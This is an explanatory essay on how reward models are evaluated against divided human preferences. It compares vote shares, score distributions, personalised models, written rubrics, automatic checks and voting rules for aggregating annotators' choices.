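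| Split among five designers | Share of pairs | Published ceiling | Own vote left out | Sixth designer (estimate) | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 65.3% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% | 64–65% | 60.0% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% | 55–56% | 60.2% |
| All pairs | 100% | 74.1% | 60.2% | 61–62% | 61.1% |

Even when all five designers agree on a pair, a sixth would agree with them only about 73% of the time, because some panels are unanimous by chance. Zhu and colleagues put the ceiling on unanimous pairs at 100% and are surprised that their model falls about 35 points short of it. The model is only about 8 points below the 73% expected of a sixth designer.

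They also say that the model has captured roughly half of the available signal, meaning half of the distance from 50% to 74.1%. Measured against a sixth designer's accuracy instead, it has captured over nine tenths. The model could still improve, since the best possible model would beat a single designer, just as it can beat inter-annotator agreement. The 61.1% may also be slightly inflated, because it comes from the best of several versions that the researchers compared on the same held-out pairs.

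*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) describes a way to avoid the circularity without hiring more annotators. The method splits each item's annotators into two groups, calculates the ceiling from the first group's votes, and scores both the model and the ceiling against the second group's votes. The disadvantage is that each group has fewer votes. A panel of five would leave three for the first group and two for the second.

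A corrected ceiling still wouldn't show whether the designers who disagree with the majority are making mistakes. Zhu and colleagues argue that the panels share a weak preference with individual variation around it, rather than containing factions with opposing tastes. Their evidence is that majority votes went in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, for only 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random rankings. But majority votes would never go in a circle if three designers ranked the images the same way and the other two ranked them in reverse order. The result therefore doesn't rule out a lasting minority taste, and a model at the ceiling would always predict the majority's choice over the minority's.

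### Flipping labels on purpose

Held-out accuracy can also stay almost the same when a reward model has changed considerably. Wu, who ran the swapped-choice experiment described earlier, also trained reward models on Anthropic's data after reversing a random share of the training labels, but left the 8,552 test labels unchanged. The middle columns of the table show what the Bradley-Terry loss should do on a pair where 70% of the original labels favour A, and the last column gives the results for the smaller of two models.

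| Training labels flipped | Recorded share for A | Best score gap | Accuracy lost in Wu's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | none |
| 10% | 66% | 0.66 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 62% | 0.49 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 58% | 0.32 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Accuracy changed little because random flips don't change which response wins most of the votes until half of the labels are flipped. But they make every vote look closer, so the gap between the scores shrinks from the start. In Wu's experiment, the average gap had halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and about 33% for a larger one.

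Wu presents this as a failure that standard evaluation can't detect, which is partly right. The model trained with 10% of labels flipped made a different choice from the model trained on the original labels on 11.3% of test pairs, yet its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower. These figures imply that about 6% of pairs went from matching the label to not matching it, and about 5% went the other way. Accuracy reflects only the difference between the two, so a developer who looked at nothing else would not see how many choices had changed. Some of the changes may come from ordinary randomness in training.

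Accuracy is meant to measure whether the model picks the recorded winner, and flipping a few training labels at random mostly leaves that ability intact. Wu also kept the test labels clean, which real projects can't do because the same annotators produce their training and test labels. If 10% of the test labels had been flipped as well, accuracy would have fallen from about 67% to 63%, and a developer would have no clean result to compare with the 63%.

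Flips can do more damage when they aren't spread evenly. Wu found that flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps wiped out nearly all of what both models had learned, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Annotators are probably least reliable on close pairs, so real mistakes may be more harmful than the random flips suggest.

To test whether the damage carried over to actual use, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model choose the one it scored highest, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. A reference model then scored the chosen responses. Choosing with a reward model trained on the original labels raised the reference score by 0.335, while choosing with one trained on half-flipped labels did no better than picking at random. The second reward model's own scores for its chosen responses still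 rose as it had more responses to choose from.

The reference, which Wu calls the "gold" model, was a reward model trained on the original labels, which nobody had checked. The test therefore measures how far each model has moved from Anthropic's annotators, regardless of how good their choices were. Wu acknowledges that the original labels already contain noise and estimates it at 10% to 15%, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and annotators. If both groups made random mistakes at the same rate, the symmetric-noise formula would put that rate at about 25%. If they differed in taste instead, much of the disagreement wouldn't be noise.

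### Benchmarks with an answer key

Public benchmarks for reward models avoid the problem by keeping only comparisons with a defensible answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) notes that human or model preferences are subjective targets, and tests accuracy on specific skills instead. For most questions, a reward model sees one correct and three incorrect responses and must score the correct one highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

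| Domain | Questions | How the developers decided which responses were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judged accuracy separately, and only responses on which they agreed were kept |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked rules such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | A majority vote among answers, then a check of every question by hand |
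| Safety | 450 | Written rules about when to comply, then a check by hand |
| Focus | 495 | The incorrect responses answered an altered version of the prompt |
| Ties | 102 | The developers wrote questions with several correct answers and checked them by hand |

The jacket question would fit well in this benchmark, but the necklace question wouldn't, because neither of its replies is incorrect. Safety questions are closer to matters of judgment, and for these the developers tried to be conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. The benchmark is therefore less likely to include a refusal that divides the public than one that nearly everyone accepts.

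The Ties domain comes closest to testing divided preferences. One of its questions asks for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct colour above every incorrect answer, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the differences among the correct ones. This rewards a model for not strongly preferring "red" to "green". But few people care which colour an assistant names, whereas annotators can have strong and opposite preferences about the length of a reply. The Ties domain tests for indifference, so it can't show how well a model represents that kind of disagreement.

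Accuracy on checkable questions is a poor predictor of accuracy on subjective ones. Jia and colleagues tested seven reward models whose scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%. On comparisons about everyday subjective topics, all seven scored between 60.0% and 68.7%. Jia and colleagues conclude that preferences on such tasks split about 70 to 30, which would put the accuracy ceiling near 70%. But the seven models may share a weakness, so their scores don't establish a ceiling. Measuring the split would require several votes on each pair.

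*Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of creative writing by ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, shows that such a plateau can be misleading. Its benchmark has 1,800 pairs of stories, poems and other texts, from which the researchers tried to remove differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length. Four conventional reward models averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing. A fifth model, which writes out its reasoning before judging, scored 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese ones. Disagreement among annotators therefore can't explain why the other four did so badly.

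The 81.8% is less general than the paper's abstract suggests, since the two other models that reason before judging scored between 50% and 63%. The average for conventional models is approximate, because the published English results for two of them are identical in every genre, probably through a copying error. The benchmark's correct answers come from trained annotators, who scored each text for creativity using a written rubric. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text, so the test excludes pairs on which they couldn't agree. A high score shows that a model can apply something like the annotators' rubric.

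### Does accuracy predict the quality of the trained system?

Developers care about reward-model accuracy mainly because they hope a more accurate reward model will train a better language model. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since reward models are trained to classify preferences rather than directly to produce good language models.

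The relationship is strongest for best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its choices. Six of the seven tasks they used to measure quality, such as mathematics, programming and factual questions, have checkable answers. The correlation is therefore good evidence that accuracy on checkable comparisons predicts performance on checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence about tasks like the necklace question.

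For reinforcement learning, the relationship was weaker. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted worse results, but reward models scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced language models of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they were built from a different base model than the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a reward model from their own base model, instead of using the published reward model.

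*R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model with each of two reward models that had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks. The reward rose steadily both times. With one reward model, the language model kept improving on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests, but with the other, its performance collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher score on the original RewardBench didn't necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers. A 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make the language model's responses longer and longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

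Held-out accuracy measures how a reward model does on typical pairs of responses, so it can miss a flaw that matters when training favors the highest-scoring responses. Suppose 1% of a language model's responses contain some pattern that the reward model wrongly gives a very high score. Only about 2% of random pairs include exactly one such response, so the flaw can lower held-out accuracy by about 2 points at most. But if the reward model is used to pick the best of 64 responses, there is a 47% chance that at least one contains the pattern and that a response with the pattern is chosen. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse by teaching the language model to produce the pattern more often.

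Benchmarks can get closer to the intended use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models follow the preferences of individual users, and reports that its scores correlate substantially better than those of other benchmarks with the results of both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. Testing against a particular user's preferences also makes it clear whose preference the model is supposed to predict.

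## What can be used in place of a true label?

Suppose ten annotators compare the two necklace replies, and six prefer the short one. A majority label would record a win for the short reply and drop the four votes for the long one. Researchers and developers can choose from at least five other targets, which differ in the data they need and in what counts as an error.

| Target | What it makes of the 6–4 vote | Data it needs | What counts as an error |
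|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | A target of 60% for the short reply | Several votes per pair, or single votes on many similar pairs | A predicted share that a survey of the chosen population contradicts |
| Distribution of scores | An average score and a spread for each reply | Comparisons, plus grades or ratings that fix the scale | A spread that doesn't match how much people's ratings vary |
| The individual | The short reply for six people, the long one for four | Several labels from each person, or a stated criterion | A choice that the person in question rejects |
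| A written standard | Whichever reply the text favours | The text, and graders to apply it | A label that contradicts the text |
| An automatic check | No winner, unless the replies differ in something testable | A known answer, or a program that tests for one | A wrong answer that passes, or a right one that fails |

### The vote share

A soft label is a training target between 0 and 1 that replaces the single winner. If the developer uses the vote share, 0.6, as the soft label, the best score gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training on the ten votes as separate examples gives the same gap, but then a pair with ten votes counts ten times as much as a pair with one.

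Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep the single winner and subtract a margin from the score gap, as the Llama 2 team did. Their margin measures how far the vote is from an even split. If k of n votes favour the short reply, the margin is |k − n/2| / (n/2), which gives 0.2 for a 6–4 vote and 1 for a unanimous one. This makes training push the scores apart more strongly on pairs where people agree. At a gap of 0.41, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has size 0.45 for the 6–4 pair and 0.64 for a unanimous pair. The loss still falls as the gap grows, so the margin doesn't teach the model to predict 60% for the 6–4 pair.

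Padmakumar and colleagues had only one human label per pair, so they trained on ten votes sampled from a Llama 3 model instead. They tested the predictions on 150 pairs for which three people had estimated how ten others would vote. On the 106 questions with several good answers, the correlation between predictions and estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 44 questions with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. This is weak evidence about real vote shares, because the training votes came from a model and the test used estimated votes.

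Soft labels can also come from reward models instead of annotators' votes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data and converted the average gap between their scores for the two responses in each pair into a soft label. For about a quarter of the pairs, the models on average favoured the response that the annotator had rejected, and the researchers treat these as probable mistakes. Some surely are, such as one annotator's choice of "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of advice on studying for a test. But if the ten models had learned to favour short replies, a sincere vote for a long reply could also get a soft label below one half.

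More recently, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared Bradley-Terry models trained on soft labels with ones trained on majority labels made from the same votes. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the models were compared by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. With MultiPref as training data, the score was 0.236 for soft labels and 0.295 for majority labels. With HelpSteer3, it was 0.267 and 0.285. Soft labels did better both times, but only the MultiPref model with soft labels beat 0.25, the score for predicting 50% every time. On RewardBench, which mostly tests correctness, the MultiPref model with majority labels was more accurate than the one with soft labels, at 75.9% to 71.7%.

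In image classification, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that human soft labels bring a model's probabilities closer to people's answers on images whose labels people disagree about.

A developer can also use single votes to train a model to predict vote shares. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, had language models read a pair of responses and state the share p of people who would prefer one of them. The reward was 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the recorded vote favoured that response and 0 if it didn't. On the necklace pair, a model that states the true share of 60% loses 0.24 on average, and a model that is certain of the short reply loses 0.40. Stating the true share earns the highest average reward, even though each example has only one vote.

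A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way on 50,000 pairs with one vote each had a mean squared error of 0.076. The same model had an error of 0.097 when it learned to imitate vote shares from 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. This suggests spreading votes over more pairs, although the difference in training method could explain the gap. An error of 0.076 is still large, equivalent to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, partly because ten votes measure the true share imprecisely. All the votes came from another language model, which Li and colleagues had asked to adopt random personas, so the experiment shows that a model can learn vote shares but does not test whether it can learn them from human votes.

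*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents the vote with several weighted reward models instead of one small score gap. The models that score the short necklace reply higher should hold 60% of the total weight. Training adds one model at a time, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, two to four models matched vote shares better than any single model that predicts only the winner. This baseline is easy to beat, because predicting only the winner of a 6–4 vote always gives a squared error of 0.16, while an ordinary reward model can avoid that error by predicting 60%. The comparison is still relevant to an assistant's behaviour, because training a language model on one reward model tends to favour whichever response scores higher.

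The main objection to a vote share is that it depends on who voted. Even if the ten annotators are a random sample, the population's share could plausibly be from 31% to 83%. If the sample is biased, collecting more votes the same way won't correct it. Suppose seven of the annotators are under 40 and five of them prefer the short reply, while only one of the three older annotators does. If half the assistant's users are over 40, weighting the two groups equally lowers the share from 60% to 52%. If 70% of users are over 40, the weighted share is 45%, so the majority preference changes to the long reply.

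Xu and colleagues recommend the remedies that survey researchers use, such as recruiting by quotas and reweighting the answers. Reweighting can't do much with only three older annotators, because three votes are too few for a reliable estimate. The best defence of the vote share is that a majority label depends just as heavily on the sample. If the developer names the population, somebody else can at least repeat the survey and correct the vote share.

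### A distribution of scores

A single score gap looks the same whether a 6–4 vote reflects indifference or strong tastes on both sides. The method that Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional preference learning tries to tell these cases apart by giving each response a range of scores. In one version, the reward model outputs an average score μ and a spread s for each response, and the chance of preferring A to B is

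Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ converts its input to a probability using the normal distribution. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. To predict 60%, the fraction has to be about 0.25. Another version divides the scale into evenly spaced scores and gives each one a probability.

The spread describes how much a response's score varies with things the reward model can't see, such as who is judging. It doesn't measure uncertainty from a lack of data, so collecting more labels shouldn't remove it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores when they trained on the helpfulness data, 77% when they trained on the harmlessness data and 53% when they pooled the two. The pooled figure is lower because pooling hides which question each annotator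 was answering.

A developer can use the spread to be cautious, ranking each response by a score near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the second version of the model then preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time, down from 32.1%, and its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

Comparisons alone can't determine how large the spread is, though, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the fraction and all the predictions unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that two quality thresholds are enough to fix the scale. For example, we could also ask people whether each necklace reply is acceptable and whether it is excellent, and place those thresholds at 0 and 1.

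| Reply | At least acceptable | Excellent | Average score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 40% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Long | 75% | 30% | 0.56 | 0.83 |

To get the spread, we convert the two percentages to positions on a standard normal curve and divide the distance between the thresholds by the distance between those positions. For the short reply, the spread is 1/(1.28 + 0.25), or 0.65. From the four numbers on the right, we can predict that 60% of people will choose the short reply, which matches the vote. We can also see that opinions about the long reply vary more.

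In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took the threshold labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. The spread of these labels needn't match the variation among people, and some of the benefit may come from the judges' knowledge. One version trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for the Bradley-Terry model. On PPE-P, which measures agreement with human preferences, it scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for the Bradley-Terry model.

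Grades from annotators can also set the scale of a model's scores. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the model that best identified pairs that divided annotators in MultiPref treats a score difference under 0.5 as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. It matched 66.4% of annotators' choices, compared with 53.3% for a model trained with the original loss, which uses only the winner.

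Zhang and colleagues then used another distributional model to search WildBench, a public benchmark, for prompts likely to divide people. They read the 50 it ranked as most divisive and found that 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. In all 21, the language model that scores WildBench rated the complying response higher.

A spread doesn't identify who holds which view. The usual calculation also treats a person's scores for the two replies as unrelated, although someone who finds the short necklace reply curt will probably like the long one more. These limits may not matter much for finding pairs that need a closer look, as in WildBench. But a developer who wants to give the four annotators the reply they prefer has to know more about them.

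### The individual user

Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) developed an early method for this, called jury learning, for classification tasks such as detecting toxic comments. Their model predicts how each annotator in the dataset would label an item. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, for instance that half its members belong to groups often targeted by online abuse. The system fills the seats with modelled annotators and combines their predicted labels. In the necklace example, a jury of twelve with equal numbers of younger and older members would cast about six votes for each reply.

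A personalised reward model skips the last step and uses each person's own predicted choice. It could satisfy all ten annotators, but it needs labels that identify who gave them, and several from each person, since a single vote could reflect either a preference or a mistake. A developer usually has no such history for a new user.

One alternative is to infer groups of voters from their votes. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list the beliefs people might hold about a question, estimate how common each belief is, and predict how its holders would answer. Suppose half of people think the brother wants a quick recommendation, and 90% of them pick the short reply. The other half think he wants help deciding, and 30% of them pick it. Combining the two groups gives the 60% vote. By Bayes' rule, a vote for the long reply has an 87.5% probability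 (0.5 × 0.7 / 0.4) of coming from the second group, so training on it changes that group's prediction most.

On a benchmark of conversation safety, the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers (0 is a perfect match) was 0.010 for this method and 0.021 for the best other method. The benchmarks covered opinions, safety, emotions about art and the quality of photographs, but not comparisons between two chatbot replies. Different sets of beliefs can fit the same votes, so the listed beliefs may not be the ones people hold.

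*Labels have Human Values* (2026) proposes a Bradley-Terry model in which scores depend on the values behind a judgment, with a separate parameter for how uncertain the choices based on each group of values are.

Users can also state what they want. Jia and colleagues trained reward models that take a criterion, such as a preference for concise responses, as input with the prompt and two responses. They had GPT-4o write criteria favouring each response, so every comparison became two examples with opposite winners. On unfamiliar topics, a 4-billion-parameter model picked the response that fitted the criteria 95.6% of the time, compared with 84.6% for GPT-4.1. The same model trained without criteria matched only 64.6% of users' original choices.

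The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o had seen both responses when it wrote the criteria. The 95.6% shows that the model can match a description to the response it fits, but not that someone who asks for concise answers would choose that response. Still, the criteria had a large effect. In a ranking of twelve language models, DeepSeek-R1 came first for in-depth analysis and last for concision, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last for in-depth analysis and first for concision.

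A model that learns what one person likes may also learn to repeat her mistakes and prejudices to her. If she chose the long necklace reply because she liked its false claim that silver never tarnishes, an accurate personal model will favour similar claims. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can create echo chambers and increase polarisation. They propose instead to offer users a small set of shared reward models, excluding any that disagree with the population unusually often.

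The theorem limits the weight held by reward models that disagree with a random annotator at least twice as often as the best model does, but the limit becomes strict only at much higher multiples. This makes it least useful where people disagree most. If even the best model disagrees 30% of the time, the worst possible model, which reverses all of the best model's choices, disagrees 70% of the time. That is only about 2.3 times as often, so no model could reach the multiples at which the limit is strict.

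A simpler reply is that a developer can let users choose the length and tone of an answer but not its facts. This works for the tarnish claim. It is harder to apply to political or moral questions, where people disagree about which parts of an answer are facts.

### A written standard

A developer can also write a rubric that defines a good response and ask graders to apply it, as in prescriptive annotation. Suppose the rubric gives one point each for recommending a metal, staying under 100 words and considering what the sister already wears. The short necklace reply scores 2 and the long one scores 1, so the short reply wins regardless of how the ten annotators voted. If a grader gives the long reply a point for recommending a metal, anyone with the rubric can show that this is an error, because the reply doesn't recommend one.

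If the last criterion is worth three points instead of one, the long reply wins by 3 to 2. The ten annotators might well split 6–4 over how many points it should be worth. They could also disagree about whether "silver is easier to match" counts as a recommendation. The rubric therefore shifts the disagreement from which reply is better to how the rubric should be written and interpreted. The same happens on a larger scale when a company publishes a specification of how its assistant should behave. Outsiders can compare a response with the specification, but the company decides what goes into it.

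Written rules can make labels much more consistent, as in Röttger and colleagues' hate-speech experiment, but people who follow the same rubric still disagree, as the annotators for LegalRewardBench did.

Language models that apply the same criteria also give different answers. In one of Jia and colleagues' harder tests, each response met some of the stated criteria, but most of the criteria favoured one of the two responses. Qwen3-32B picked the intended response 74.3% of the time, GPT-4.1 72.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.8%. Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro must therefore have chosen differently on at least a tenth of the pairs.

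When instructions don't fully specify how to choose between responses, a judge's own tendencies can decide the result. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model a general prompt for comparing responses and tested it on pairs of refusals that had divided human annotators. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of their comparisons and lost 12%. Refusals that clearly stated a complete inability to comply won 22% and lost 71%.

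A text helps because people who disagree about it can identify the sentence at issue and its authors can rewrite it, whereas two annotators who just like different replies have nothing similar to work on. Xu and colleagues compare this kind of decision to the ruling of a court that has to issue one binding judgment but publishes the dissenting opinions with it. A developer could likewise train on the rubric's winner and keep the reasons of the four annotators who preferred the other reply, to help whoever next revises the rubric.

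### An automatic check

For some pairs, a program can test the responses directly. If six of the ten annotators had chosen the reply that gives the jacket's price as $100, a calculator would show that all six were wrong. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses this kind of test as its target, the only one of the five that supplies ground truth.

For the necklace pair, a program can count the words and look for the name of a metal. It could also compare any claims about silver with a reference work. If the long reply says that silver never tarnishes, the comparison would catch the error, but someone still has to decide whether one false sentence outweighs three paragraphs of otherwise useful advice.

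Treating the votes themselves as an answer key doesn't help. A model rewarded for matching a randomly chosen annotator does best by always giving the most common answer, "short". In Li, Song and colleagues' experiments on a benchmark of survey opinions, a 4-billion-parameter model rewarded for exact matches ended up about five times as far from people's actual answers as one rewarded for accurate probabilities (0.182 versus 0.036).

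The most serious objection is that training on a check improves what the check measures and may neglect everything else. The reply "Gold" would satisfy a reward for naming a metal in under 100 words. Skill at checkable comparisons also doesn't reliably carry over to subjective ones, as Jia and colleagues found when they tested seven reward models.

Developers can use a check only to remove failures before people compare the rest, as Qu and colleagues did for TripScore. The check prevents popular mistakes from winning, but it doesn't resolve the experts' disagreements, so the developer needs one of the other targets for those.

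### Choosing a voting rule

Even a perfect estimate of the vote share doesn't determine what an assistant should write. Suppose a reward model has learned the correct gap of 0.41, and the developer trains a language model on it. With a penalty strength β of 1, training multiplies the odds of the short reply by 1.5, so a model that began by writing both replies equally often would write the short one 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 58, and the same model would write the long reply less than 2% of the time. The reward model represents the four dissenting votes correctly in both cases, but β, which developers usually think of as a technical setting, determines how much those votes affect what the language model writes.

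Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to use a divided vote more deliberately. The assistant could show both replies, combine them, or let the user pick a point of view. It could also choose a reply at random in proportion to the votes, which preserves variety over many conversations but gives some people a reply they dislike. They add that on highly contested issues, giving a neutral answer or declining to answer may be safer than reproducing the population's opinions.

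If the assistant has to give everyone the same reply, someone has to choose a rule for combining preferences. Suppose there is also a medium-length reply, and the ten annotators rate all three replies from 0 to 10.

| Reply | Rating from each of the six | Rating from each of the four | Average | Lower of the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
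| Long | 5 | 9 | 6.6 | 5 |

The short reply wins under majority rule, beating each of the others 6–4. It also has the highest Borda count, so standard training would rank it first. The long reply has the highest average rating. The medium reply wins if the criterion is to do as well as possible for the worst-off group, which some training methods already use.

All three results come from the same ten people's ratings, so collecting more data about these people wouldn't show which rule is correct. Choosing majority rule means deciding that the four annotators' strong dislike of the short reply shouldn't count for more than the other six's milder objection to the long one. Choosing the average means deciding that stronger dislike should count for more, and that one person's 9 is worth the same as another's. Protecting the worst-off group can mean giving most people a reply they like less.

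Choosing among the five targets also means deciding whose judgment should count. A personal model puts each user's wishes first, while a written standard gives the people who wrote it authority over those wishes. A developer can measure how well a vote share predicts new votes or how often graders agree, and these measurements can inform the choice, but they don't settle whose judgment should count. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their margins leave this question open, and add that it may be a mistake to assume conflicting preferences need to be combined at all.

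An explicit voting rule at least makes the decision visible, whereas the Borda count in standard training is easy to overlook. If a developer states the rule, who could vote and what they voted on, others can check those choices and apply a different rule to the same votes to see which results change. In Gordon and colleagues' field evaluation, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications, so who votes can matter in practice.

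Publishing the rule can also make it easier to manipulate. With two replies and majority rule, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. But under the average rule in the table, the six annotators who like the short reply best could make it win by rating the medium and long replies 0 instead of 6 and 5. The averages would then be 5.2 for the short reply, 2.4 for the medium and 3.6 for the long.
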